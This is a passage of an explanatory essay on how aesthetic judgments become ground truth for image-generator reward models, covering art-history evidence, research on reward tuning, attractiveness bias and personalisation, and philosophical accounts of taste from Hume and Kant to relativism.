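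These experiments showed people the same pictures repeatedly, but people who use image generators mostly see new pictures in a familiar style. Cutting mentions an experiment with Chinese characters and polygons in which repetition also increased liking for unseen examples of the same type, though less than for the repeated ones. As generated images spread, the public's ratings of their usual style could therefore change even if the images don't. Meskin and colleagues' result suggests that the ratings could rise or fall.

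### A critic's scores and three centuries of prices

Art history offers a much longer record. In 1708 the French critic Roger de Piles published a table that marked famous painters out of 20 for composition, drawing, colour and expression:

| Painter | Composition | Drawing | Colour | Expression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raphael | 17 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 65 |
| Rubens | 18 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 65 |
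| Rembrandt | 15 | 6 | 17 | 12 | 50 |
| Michelangelo | 8 | 17 | 4 | 8 | 37 |
| Caravaggio | 6 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 28 |

In *Taste Endures!*, Graddy (2013) compared these scores with later sale prices and found that works by the higher-rated painters gained more in value. An earlier version of the study, *The Extraordinary Art Critic Roger de Piles (1635-1709)*, splits the painters at a total score of 44. From 1920 to 2010, prices for those above 44 rose by 7.32% a year before inflation, compared with 3.53% for the rest. Over ninety years, an investor in the higher-rated group would end up with about 25 times as much money as an investor in the other. In separate data for 1740 to 1960, the rates were much closer, at 1.97% and 1.55%, and the difference could be chance.

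De Piles had an advantage because the painters he scored were born on average about 150 years before his table and already had established reputations. Prices also reflect more than taste. According to *A History of the Art Market in 35 Record-Breaking Sales*, they can't be separated from changes in wealth and power, and small pictures by Gerrit Dou set three world records within a century because of French and British enthusiasm for Dutch art. Many of the finest works never come up for sale. Only one painting by Michelangelo appears in Graddy's modern sales data, so the prices are a weak test of de Piles's low score for him.

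Painters' total scores tracked prices more consistently over time than their scores for individual qualities did. Among painters with equal scores for the other three qualities, an extra point for drawing was associated with a price about 11% higher between 1791 and 1810, but about 11% lower between 1911 and 1930. The premium for an extra point for colour rose from about 6% to 13% between the same periods, though that trend is less clear. A model trained on eighteenth-century prices might therefore have identified many of the painters valued in 1920 while giving drawing far too much weight.

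### Which painters stayed famous

Art historians' opinions are a more direct record of taste than prices. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2005), in *Persistence and Fashion in Art*, followed 253 Italian Renaissance painters through seven histories of art, from Giorgio Vasari's *Lives* of 1568 to a dictionary of 1996. They ranked painters by the space or number of mentions each received. Half of Vasari's top 56 were still in the top 56 in 1996. If the two lists were unrelated, about 12 would have been. Nine painters, including Michelangelo, Raphael, Leonardo and Titian, were in the top group in all seven histories.

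The historians' tastes may have been less alike than their agreement suggests, because they read one another. Jacob Burckhardt, who supplied the list for 1855, copied out more than 700 excerpts from Vasari. *The test of time* (2013), a study of how encyclopedias ranked seventeenth-century painters from the Low Countries, also stresses that early choices shape later ones (path dependence). Ginsburgh and Weyers doubt that copying alone could sustain a consensus for four centuries, but acknowledge that their data can't separate quality from social agreement.

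The amount of space a historian gives an artist is also an imperfect measure of admiration. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2010), in *On the Formation of Canons*, point out that the seventeenth-century French historian André Félibien was lukewarm about Veronese but gave him more space than he gave Leonardo.

Their later study also looks at why some painters joined the top group late. Vasari preferred Florentines, so Tintoretto and Veronese didn't enter the group until Félibien. Duccio rose around 1900, when the critic Bernard Berenson credited him with a famous Madonna that Vasari had attributed to Cimabue. Berenson was correcting a factual error, so rankings can change for reasons other than taste.

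This stability may not extend to other people or newer art. Ginsburgh and Weyers studied only painters from before about 1600, so no modern artist could displace any of them. They also note that Francis Haskell's earlier study of collectors found more shifts in taste than they found among historians. Contest voters and online workers may be more like collectors in this respect.

### Models trained on old ratings

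AVA appeared in 2012, so its contest votes are at least fourteen years old. Researchers still use models trained on them, such as the LAION predictor. Any photographic fashion DPChallenge's members followed at the time is part of the ground truth for these models.

Generated images have changed faster than photographs. Maerten and colleagues argue that reward models trained on older generated images can't judge the appeal of current ones and may steer generators towards old artefacts. One plausible reason is that early generators often produced malformed hands and faces, so in many old comparisons people presumably chose the image with fewer faults. A model that learned mainly to spot faults has little basis for choosing between two images that have none.

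Maerten and colleagues' own results fit the argument but don't isolate the effect of a model's age. They tested several models on average ratings of images from Flux 2 and Nano Banana. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.15 for the LAION predictor, 0.23 for ImageReward (whose preference data date from 2023), 0.51 for HPSv3 (from 2025) and 0.53 for their own model. The newer models did better, but they also differ from the older ones in network architecture, dataset size and the questions raters answered. Maerten and colleagues' model also had the advantage of training on ratings from the same survey.

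A cleaner test would train identical models on equal numbers of votes from different periods, then compare them on the same recent votes. The Arena votes behind Ban and colleagues' reward model run from April 2025 to June 2026, which is long enough for a small version of this test. If the model trained on older votes did worse, the cause could be outdated images or a change in voters' taste. Having current voters judge the older images again would separate these two causes.

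### What to do with old labels

Discarding every label older than a certain date treats all old judgments as errors, including those that people would still make today. It can also make scores less accurate. Suppose an AVA photograph received 210 votes, and the average score people would give it has since moved by 0.4 points. One vote typically lies about 1.44 points from a photograph's average, so the average of ten new votes would typically be wrong by about 0.46 points (1.44 / √10). The old average would be wrong by about 0.41 points, almost entirely because taste has changed. The new votes alone would be more accurate once there were about 13 of them, when their typical error would fall to 0.40 points.

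A developer could keep the old votes but give them less weight, which treats a judgment as more likely to be wrong the older it gets. If the weight halves every three years, a vote from 2012 counts about 4% as much as a vote from 2026, so 210 old votes count about as much as eight new ones. But three years is a guess unless someone has measured how fast taste changes, and the right number probably differs between fashion photographs and landscapes. In AVA, all the votes for a photograph come from one contest and are equally old, so weighting by age can't correct the photograph's score without new votes. It only reduces how much the photograph affects training.

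Giving the model the date of each vote avoids treating old taste as error. An old vote stays correct as a record of its time, and the developer can get a current score by setting the date to the present. But old votes are usually for old images. In the earlier example, a model that saw only the 5.4 and the 6.2 might attribute the whole rise to the date. It would then predict that people in 2026 would rate the old images 6.2, when they actually rate them 5.0. Having people re-rate even a few hundred old images would help correct this. The data would still contain no evidence about taste after the last votes.

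The most conservative choice is to trust only judgments that last, for instance by training on pairs of images that people ranked in the same order in both 2022 and 2026. This treats fashion as error, even when it is what people want now. It suits a museum choosing what to preserve better than a company making next month's advertisements. As when developers leave out contested pairs, the remaining pairs will tend to differ greatly in quality, so the model would learn little about close calls. Developers would also have to wait years before using any judgments of new styles.

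Two checks may also be too few. Botticelli was in Vasari's top group in 1568 but not in Félibien's a century later, so a developer who kept only the painters in both groups would have excluded him. He was back in the top group by 1855.

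## What happens when image generators are tuned to a learned score

A score learned from old votes or a narrow group of raters does limited harm while people only use it to rank existing pictures. It matters more when developers use it to filter a generator's training images or to tune the generator, because it then affects which pictures get made. Developers can also leave the generator unchanged, have it make several images for each prompt, and show the user only the highest-scoring one.

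Tuning is now common. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the documentation of the 18 downloadable generators on Arena's leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had been tuned to human preferences, three had not, and the documentation didn't make clear whether the other five had.

### From a slight preference to a single style

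Suppose a generator makes half its harbour pictures bright and half muted, and 51% of viewers prefer the bright ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this preference gives a score gap of ln(0.51 / 0.49), or 0.04. If the pictures differ in no other way, a service that makes four and keeps the top-scoring one will show a muted picture only when all four are muted, which happens one time in 16. About 94% of users therefore get a bright picture, although 49% of viewers prefer a muted one. If the service makes 24 pictures instead, almost everyone gets a bright one.

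Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, apply the same 51:49 split to language models. A model tuned only to maximise its reward would always give the majority's answer. Because the reward model in their example is perfectly accurate, the maximising alone makes the minority's answer disappear.

Real pictures differ in many ways, so some muted ones will score higher than some bright ones. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of each, the scores of both kinds follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and bright pictures average half a point more. A random bright picture then scores higher than a random muted one 64% of the time. But bright pictures make up 71% of the top tenth of the collection and 80% of the top hundredth, so a developer who trains on only the highest-scoring pictures gets mostly bright ones.

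Tuning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off between the score and this penalty:

new probability of an image is proportional to old probability × e^(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. In the harbour example, where the score gap is 0.04, it has this effect:

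| β | Bright pictures after tuning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 98% |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the output concentrates on the highest-scoring images that the original generator could have made. A β of 1 reproduces the viewers' split only because the generator started with equal numbers of each kind of picture. If it had started with 90% muted pictures, it would still make about 90% muted pictures. Whether tuning leaves less variety than people want therefore depends on the score, the starting model and the standard of comparison, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also says.

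Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory makes the output match the split in preferences regardless of the generator's starting point. This reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41% in tests on two language models, but they didn't try it on images.

### Measuring the loss of variety

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what tuning does to FLUX.1-dev, a widely used generator. The researchers tuned it to HPSv2.1, the predecessor of HPSv3, with a method that makes a group of images and shifts the generator towards those that score above the group's average. They then gave it 3,200 prompts asking for particular kinds of people, artistic styles, layouts and lighting.

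The average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.310 to 0.367, but the measure of artistic style coverage fell from 0.179 to 0.044. Because the prompts had named the styles, the tuned generator was failing to follow instructions and also becoming less varied by default. A separate aesthetic predictor scored the tuned generator's images lower than the original's (5.89 against 6.42), so some of the gain in HPSv2.1 scores probably came from exploiting quirks in HPSv2.1.

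Researchers disagree about why variety is lost. Chen and colleagues blame biases in the reward model, such as high scores for glossy images, and add a learned correction to the way it represents the prompt. With the correction, style coverage rose to 0.253, above the original generator's, and the score still reached 0.343. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) instead attributes the loss to scoring each image separately. An image gets the same reward whether it is the first of its kind or the hundredth, so variety earns no extra reward. The harbour example supports this explanation, since an unbiased score also led to uniform pictures. But the correction's success suggests that bias made the problem worse in FLUX.

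### Asking for an ugly picture

Artists and satirists sometimes want pictures that most people would find unpleasant. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, an early version of their position paper, tested whether image generators would make them. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and had a language model rewrite them to ask for unconventional or deliberately ugly qualities, such as blur, clashing colours, bad lighting or a gloomy mood. Ten generators then made one image from each caption, both original and rewritten.

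An AI judge then decided which of the two images better fitted the rewritten caption. A generator that had complied even slightly should have won with the second image. The table shows how often six of the generators did:

| Generator | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nano Banana (Google) | 99% |
| Flux Krea, tuned to its developers' own taste | 78% |
| Flux Dev | 56% |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev tuned to HPSv2.1 and a measure of how well images match prompts) | 36% |
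| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 71% |
| The same model tuned to PickScore, another reward model | 69% |

The comparison between Flux Dev and DanceFlux is the most informative, because DanceFlux is a tuned version of Flux Dev. Ties counted as failures, so DanceFlux didn't necessarily make a prettier picture in the other 64% of cases. For Stable Diffusion, the two-point drop could be chance. However, when HPSv3 scored the images meant to be ugly against the original captions, their average rose from 6.5 before tuning to 10.7 after. The tuned generator still made some of the requested changes, but the results looked more polished. Flux Krea did well despite its tuning, but it started from an earlier version of Flux, so its developers' taste may not explain the result.

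Guo and colleagues also gave reward models the rewritten caption and both images. With ties excluded, HPSv3 scored the requested image above the one that ignored the request in only 38% of pairs. The figure was 57% for HPSv2.1, 76% for ImageReward and 85% for PickScore.

CLIP and BLIP, which match text to images and haven't been trained on preferences, scored 91% and 97%. The researchers conclude that the captions were not too difficult and that preference training caused the failures. These two scores may overstate how well the models matched captions to images, though. By a rough calculation from the published results, the ugly image was the right answer in at least nine pairs out of ten, so a model that favoured ugly images would also have done well. HPSv3's 38% is still far too low to be explained by hard captions.

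In a more controlled test, the researchers generated an image of a happy person, then edited the face to look angry, afraid or sad, keeping everything else as similar as possible. When the caption described an angry person, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher than the happy one only 19% of the time. The figures were 32% for fear and 44% for sadness.

Famous paintings also scored badly. HPSv3 gave Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* only 1.73, although the prompt asked for Fauvism, the style of unnatural colour that began with this painting. Images that Nano Banana made from ordinary captions averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of about 3. HPSv3 was trained mostly on generated images and photographs, so its scores may be unreliable for old paintings in general. Guo and colleagues reply that the reason doesn't matter much, because tuning a generator to these scores will make it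 less likely to produce such pictures anyway.

They also argue that even a standard that suits most users shouldn't override what a particular user has asked for. They compare a generator that does this to a pineapple sorter that discards any fruit without the flavour most people prefer, even when the customer has ordered a sour one.

A general preference may still be a reasonable default when a user has asked for nothing else. Someone who types only "a harbour" probably wants a pleasant picture. But Guo and colleagues used prompts that did ask for something specific, and tuning weakened the response to those as well. A default can also be too uniform. In the harbour example, nobody asked for a particular style, and nearly half the viewers got the style they liked less.

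### Attractive faces and image quality

Mannering and colleagues looked for one preference that might be raising scores without people noticing. They had 47 people rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their own aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated how attractive each face was.

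The test compared the two real photographs in each set, since the quality of image generation couldn't explain a difference in their ranks. Under both instructions, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference), though the tendency was weaker for fidelity. One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have given higher ratings to faces they had already placed first.

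To estimate the effect on a leaderboard, the researchers used the participants' choices to simulate a contest between real and generated faces. When the researchers picked less attractive real faces and more attractive generated ones, the generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, which means winning about 67% of comparisons. When they reversed the selection, the real faces led by only about 12 points.

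The difference in average attractiveness was 34 points out of 100 in the first simulation and 10 in the second, so the two are not symmetrical. A straight line through the two results has a slope of about three Elo points per point of attractiveness. It also puts generated faces slightly ahead when attractiveness is equal, so participants may not have seen the real photographs as better images. The researchers describe the simulation as evidence that leaderboards are vulnerable, not as a measurement of how far any real leaderboard is distorted.

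Reward models showed the same preference. The researchers took 100 faces and used software to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, such as age, make-up and attractiveness. For four of the five preference models they tested, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score:

| Preference model | Correlation with attractiveness | Rank among 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
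| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

Editing one attribute can change others, including image quality. On unedited photographs, HPSv3's scores still correlated with attractiveness, but at only 0.35. ImageReward may be the exception because its raters were told to judge fidelity, harmlessness and how well the image matched the text, with little emphasis on personal taste.

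The researchers used the LAION predictor as a comparison that had not learned human preferences, but it did learn from people's ratings. Attractiveness was not among its five strongest correlates, which suggests that a score learned from people doesn't always favour attractive faces. Whether it does may depend on which pictures people rate and what question they are asked.

Tuning to a learned score can make an image contradict its prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", then repeatedly adjusted the random noise it starts from to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate model that predicts attractiveness from 0 to 1 gave the faces an average of 0.15 before the adjustments and 0.87 after. The HPSv2.1 score is supposed to reflect how well an image fits its prompt, but it rose while the fit got worse. In a smaller test with three prompts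 and 300 faces, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male. Most faces whose apparent age changed looked younger.

Reward tuning isn't the only source of idealised faces. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, had women and non-binary social media users evaluate 1,200 generated images of people. Of these, 86.5% showed lighter skin tones, and participants rated 74% as showing younger people. One of the two generators was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which Mannering and colleagues list as not tuned to preferences. Its training images or its developers' other choices must therefore account for at least some of this pattern.

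### When a shared preference counts as a bias

Few aesthetic preferences are as widely shared as the preference for attractive faces, which Mannering and colleagues call a bias. Vessel and colleagues found more agreement about faces than about landscapes, buildings or artworks. If the ground truth is whatever most raters choose, then higher scores for attractive faces are correct, and removing the preference from a reward model would probably make it worse at predicting raters' votes.

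We can call the preference for attractive faces a bias only if we have a standard other than the votes. This study uses fidelity, meaning how well made an image is regardless of who appears in it. Favouring attractive faces was a mistake for participants ranking by fidelity, but a correct answer for those ranking by aesthetic preference. The two groups could produce identical rankings, so even unanimous agreement wouldn't show which question participants had answered.

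People also widely prefer sharp photographs to blurred ones, but hardly anyone would call that a bias in a measure of quality. Somebody has to decide which shared preferences belong in the score. Mannering and colleagues propose that attractiveness should affect the score only when the prompt asks for it. Their correction works like this:

adjusted score = original score + a × predicted attractiveness + b

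They choose a and b so that the adjusted score contains as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The same method could remove a preference for saturated colours or sharp focus, so developers need some other basis for deciding which preferences to remove. It also depends on a model trained on other people's average attractiveness ratings, although about half of the stable variation in Hönekopp's face ratings was private taste.

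### Tuning images to one person's taste

If a general score makes pictures too uniform, developers could use a personal score for each user. Maerten and colleagues tested this with their PAMELA model. A language model wrote 20 versions of a prompt, an unmodified Flux 2 turned each into an image, and PAMELA predicted how much a particular person would like it. The prompt whose image scored highest became the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds.

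Six people whose ratings had been part of the model's training data then made 7,650 comparisons between images from 18 prompts. They chose the image they preferred without knowing how it had been made. A Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into scores on the Elo scale:

| Images tuned to | Score | Chance of beating an untuned image |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Another participant's taste | 1038 | 53% |
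| Nothing (untuned) | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align, another general model | 922 | 37% |

Tuning to the viewer's own taste raised the score by 49 points, compared with 22 for tuning to somebody else's. Those 22 points can't depend on knowing the viewer, but the remaining 27, or 55% of the gain, appear to be personal. In a direct comparison, an image tuned to the viewer would beat one tuned to another participant about 54% of the time.

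Even that may overstate what personalisation adds. An image tuned to one other person reflects that person's peculiarities, which the viewer may dislike. A fairer comparison would use images tuned to PAMELA's prediction of average taste, which might well score above 1038, but Maerten and colleagues didn't include any. They also chose people with divergent rating habits for their examples of personal tuning. If these were the same six people, the personal share would probably be smaller for more typical users.

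HPSv3's poor result is surprising, because the model had predicted individual ratings almost as well as PAMELA did. But choosing the best of many images is a harder test than ranking ordinary ones. Suppose that 100 images are equally good and the model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring image will typically be scored about 2.5 points too high, and it is chosen only because of that error. If the errors favour a certain look, every round of selection adds more of it. Maerten and colleagues report that images tuned to HPSv3 and Q-Align drifted towards an oversaturated "AI look".

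PAMELA's scores also contain errors, but it was trained on images from Flux 2, the generator used in this test, so it was probably more reliable on these pictures. Images tuned to another participant's taste scored 79 points higher than images tuned to HPSv3, so about three-quarters of PAMELA's 106-point lead over HPSv3 did not depend on the viewer's own taste. Tuning to a general score doesn't always make images worse. The generator that Ban and colleagues tuned to Arena votes beat its untuned version in most comparisons, although an AI model judged them.

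The gain from personalization could be even smaller for a new user. The six participants' vectors were learned from their own ratings, but a new user would need borrowed ones, which made predictions slightly worse in the earlier tests. Maerten and colleagues didn't test whether new users prefer images tuned with borrowed vectors.

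## What could make an aesthetic judgment correct

The six people who compared images tuned to their own taste only had to say which ones they liked, so nobody else could correct them. But people also call pictures good or bad, and they argue about it as though somebody could be wrong. If so, a model could reproduce every rating in its training data and still give wrong answers about which pictures are beautiful.

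In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume observed that common sense supports two opposing views. One is the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes. On this view, a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people can feel differently about one object without any of them being wrong. The other is that some judgments of taste are mistaken, since anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, alongside Milton would sound as foolish as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume noticed that we believe all tastes are equal mainly when the works we are comparing are close in merit.

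### Hume's qualified critics

Hume accepted that beauty exists only in the minds of viewers. But he thought some qualities naturally please a mind in good working order, much as an object's true colour is the one a healthy eye sees in daylight. A person with jaundice can't judge colours properly, and Hume thought most people were similarly unfit to judge art. They may miss fine details, lack practice, have seen too few works to make comparisons, be prejudiced, or fail to grasp how a work's parts fit together. He defined the standard of taste as the "joint verdict" of the rare critics who have none of these faults.

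Hume illustrated the ability to notice fine details with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. A data-cleaning rule that drops raters far from the average might have dropped both men. However, the key proves only that they could taste leather and iron, and no such physical evidence could prove that the wine was otherwise good.

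Hume would reject most rating data. He wanted critics to look at a work more than once, because "a flutter or hurry of thought" spoils the first viewing. He also wanted them to consider what the work is for and imagine themselves as its intended audience. He might therefore have objected more to AVA's voters judging photographs quickly, with no check on their experience, than to their judging them against a theme.

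Hume also left room for disagreement. A man's favorite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. When people differ because of temperament, or because of the age and country they live in, and neither has any defect as a judge, "we seek in vain for a standard" to settle the matter. Hume would accept the shared verdict of qualified critics as ground truth, but would accept several answers where they differ for these reasons.

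Repeated ratings can't identify which differences are blameless, because a prejudice can last a lifetime, and it would then count as private taste.

### Choosing the critics, and caring what they think

Hume's account can look circular, because it defines good works as those good critics admire and seems to pick out good critics by their admiration for good works. He replied that whether someone has practice, good sense and freedom from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. He also had a way to identify some good works without asking critics. Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased readers in Paris and London, after the fashions and rivalries that might have affected his reputation had passed.

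A developer could choose raters the same way. Candidates would first judge older works with lasting reputations, and those who judged them well would then rate newly generated pictures, which have no such reputation yet. This works only if the skill carries over, and a fine judge of Dutch portraits may know nothing about anime. Lasting fame is also imperfect evidence, because art historians influence one another through their writing, and a painting that nobody exhibited had no chance to earn a reputation.

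Finding people without prejudice is even harder. In the same essay, Hume claimed without evidence that the crudest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration.

In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why anyone else should care what the right critics prefer, even if those critics exist and agree. Someone who enjoys Thomas Kinkade's cosy cottages already gets pleasure from them, and learning that experts prefer Millais doesn't reduce it. Levinson answered that works which pass the test of time can give people more rewarding experiences than other works do. Critics who are good at appreciating those works are therefore a useful guide to other works we would find rewarding if we learned to appreciate them.

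*A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, an essay that builds on Levinson's, treats the standard as a way to predict which works will please us most. On this reading, a critic's verdict is a long-range forecast that experience could prove wrong. Even a correct forecast may not be worth acting on. Learning to enjoy difficult paintings can take years, and a person might stop enjoying paintings of cottages along the way. If everyone followed the critics' advice, tastes would also become more alike, which is a loss for people who value having a taste of their own.

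### Kant's demand for agreement

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant distinguished the beautiful from the merely pleasant. If I call a wine pleasant, I should accept the correction that it is pleasant to me. Kant thought it would be absurd to call a building "beautiful to me", because anyone who calls something beautiful demands that everyone else agree. This demand is not a prediction, since I can call a building beautiful while knowing that most people dislike it.

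Goree and colleagues explain that Kant based the demand on his belief that the mental conditions for judging beauty are essentially the same in all rational people. On this view, people disagree because their judgments depend on their own interests, such as desire or the hope of some benefit. A disinterested judgment sets these aside. For example, a hungry person who admires a painting of a feast should ask whether they would admire it as much after dinner.

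Kant also denied that any rule or any amount of praise can prove a thing beautiful. If a hundred people praise a poem, I may have a good reason to read it again, but their praise can't make me find it beautiful. Kant would accept no rating as ground truth for beauty, because even unanimous ratings would show only that everyone happened to feel the same pleasure. The raters in Vienna who guessed what people in general would like weren't making his kind of judgment either, since he was concerned with what people ought to agree on.

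Kant's argument is weak where it moves from shared mental abilities to shared responses. Two people may have the same abilities and still respond differently to a picture because they have seen different pictures before. Kant himself recognised that people cannot be certain their own judgments are free of interest. If two sincere people each demand the other's agreement, his theory implies that at least one of them is wrong but gives them no reliable way to find out which.

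### Whose view counts as neutral

Goree and colleagues argue that aesthetic models rely on a version of Kant's theory. The mean score corresponds to the universal judgment. The factors that personalised models use to explain departures from the mean, such as personality or a liking for certain subjects, correspond to what Kant called interests.

The comparison is useful but loose, because averaging only cancels out interests that differ from person to person. It doesn't weaken an interest that nearly everyone shares. Desire is Kant's standard example of an interest to set aside, yet reward models trained on people's choices score attractive faces higher.

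Feminist philosophers object more deeply that thinkers have usually described the supposedly neutral viewer as someone like themselves. Kant thought that women had a natural affinity for the pretty and decorative, and men for the sublime. His contemporary Edmund Burke associated light skin with beauty. Goree and colleagues quote the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who wrote in 2004 that the preferences of people "already culturally accredited" became the standards for everyone else. Thinkers who believed their own taste was universal could then dismiss other people's as irrational or incomplete.

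Goree and colleagues turned the dispute into two sets of predictions. If Kant is right, average scores should fit everyone about equally well, and a person's interests should explain any disagreement. If the feminist critics are right, average scores should fit some people better than others, for reasons that no list of characteristics captures. Their relabelling experiment favoured the feminist critics' predictions, though chance could explain much of the variation between people.

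Even better data wouldn't decide between the two philosophies. The answer key to an arithmetic test is correct even though it matches some pupils' answers better than others', and an average that fitted everyone could still reflect a prejudice they all shared. Kant could also reply that the experiment asked which photograph people enjoyed more, so it measured what they found pleasant and had no bearing on beauty.

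In *When Algorithms Approach Subjective Problems, Who Are They Correct For?*, a plain-language account of the work, Goree concludes that no neutral perspective on taste exists and that averaging many people's views doesn't create one. The history doesn't prove this, but it shows that confident claims to neutrality have often been false, so anyone who makes a new one should have to defend it.

If no perspective is neutral, as the critique holds, it is unclear how anyone can say that academies were wrong to neglect women's paintings. One answer is that we can recognise an unfair procedure without knowing what result a fair one would have produced. For example, a jury that never looked at a painting has produced no evidence about the painting's quality. The critics could therefore accept ratings as ground truth about the people who gave them, if the dataset records who they were.

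### Taste and social position

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu explained the neutral viewer in terms of class. *Distinction* (1979) draws on 1960s surveys of French people, whose taste in music, food and pictures varied with education and social background. When asked which subjects would make a beautiful photograph, people with more education were more likely to include ordinary ones such as cabbages.

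Bourdieu argued that people learn at home and at school to look at a picture's form instead of its subject, and that this comes most easily to those who don't have to worry about money. Looking this way then marks them as superior to people who prefer a picture of a sunset. In his view, Kant's account of the disinterested viewer described an educated class that mistook its own training for human nature. Darda and Cross's results are consistent with this, since Western art experts were the only group in their study that didn't prefer paintings of recognisable things.

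Where a taste comes from doesn't settle whether it is correct. Skill at mathematics also varies with schooling, and theorems are still true for everyone. But anyone with the training can check a mathematical proof, while art experts rely mostly on their agreement with one another. If they agree because they had the same education, their agreement is much weaker evidence about the art.

Bourdieu's claim was about groups, and especially about whose taste gets treated as good taste, so it isn't refuted by recent data in which education and age have added little to predictions of what an individual will like. He would accept an expert panel's scores as an accurate record of what a particular part of society admires, but he would expect the panel to present them as a measure of good taste.

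### Disagreement without a mistake

A different view is that two people can contradict each other about art while neither is wrong. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), imagines that Olivia thinks Matisse a better artist than Picasso, while Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the paintings well and have thought carefully. Most of us would say that neither has made a mistake, but a short argument seems to prove that one of them has:

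- If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue.
- If Matisse is not better, Olivia believes something untrue.
- Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken.

We could avoid the conclusion by saying that Olivia means only "I prefer Matisse" and Felicity means only "I don't", since both statements can be true. But then the two women aren't disagreeing, any more than if one had said "My name is Olivia" and the other "My name is not Olivia".

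Kölbel has another objection to this way out. Suppose that on Monday I believe Matisse is better, and I also believe that I prefer Matisse. By Wednesday, after studying the paintings again, I have changed my mind. I now think my first belief was false but my second was true, because I did prefer Matisse on Monday. The two beliefs must therefore have been different. He thinks the same problem arises if "better" means "my group's standard ranks it higher" or "the experts my society recognises rank it higher". A mean score would establish something like the claim about a group, and a panel of designers or artists would establish something like the claim about experts. If Kölbel is right, Olivia meant neither of these claims.

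His solution is to make truth relative to a perspective. "Matisse is better" can be true from Olivia's perspective and false from Felicity's, and a person is mistaken only if they believe something that is untrue from their own perspective. A claim about the number of chairs in a room has to be true from every perspective or false from every perspective, so if two people disagree about it, at least one of them is mistaken.

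People can still be wrong about taste. In another of Kölbel's examples, Bob ranks two film stars by their looks but has forgotten what one of them looked like, and a photograph could correct him. This fits the distinction between private taste and rating error fairly well. A score that a rater would withdraw after a second look was probably a mistake. If they would stand by it, it can be correct for them even if nobody else agrees. A relativist would therefore accept a person's considered ratings as ground truth for that person, treat the distribution of ratings as a record of how many people hold each view, and give the mean no special authority.

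In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) asks in what sense two people still disagree if each is right by their own standard. He proposes that people should assess all judgments by their own standard, including judgments that others made. At ten he called fish sticks delicious, and now he says they aren't. He thinks his younger self was wrong, not merely that his taste has changed. Similarly, someone today could say that a voter in a 2012 contest was wrong about a photograph, while accepting the vote as a true record of what the voter liked.

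MacFarlane suggests that people argue about taste, even when neither side can be proved wrong, to bring their tastes closer together. Disagreement is uncomfortable, so it encourages people to look for a shared standard. In his later book, *Assessment Sensitivity* (MacFarlane, 2014), he avoids the phrase "faultless disagreement" as "dangerously ambiguous". If "faultless" only means "well supported by one's evidence", two scientists with different evidence can disagree faultlessly about the age of the Earth, even though their disagreement has nothing to do with relativism.

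Relativism explains disagreement over whether Matisse or Picasso is the better painter more easily than disagreement over whether Milton or Ogilby is the better poet. Baker, in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, argues that relativists have trouble explaining why some disagreements about art seem faultless and others don't, and draws on Hume for an alternative. If someone thought a careless scribble was better than anything by Matisse, most people would suspect that they had missed something, but a relativist can say so only if that person has gone wrong by their own standard.

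*Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* raises another problem for relativism. A faultless disagreement never gives either person a reason to reconsider, but disagreement often should. A relativist can answer that we seldom know in advance whether a disagreement is faultless. If a friend with similar taste hates a picture I love, I may have overlooked something I would dislike too.

### What the instructions ask of raters

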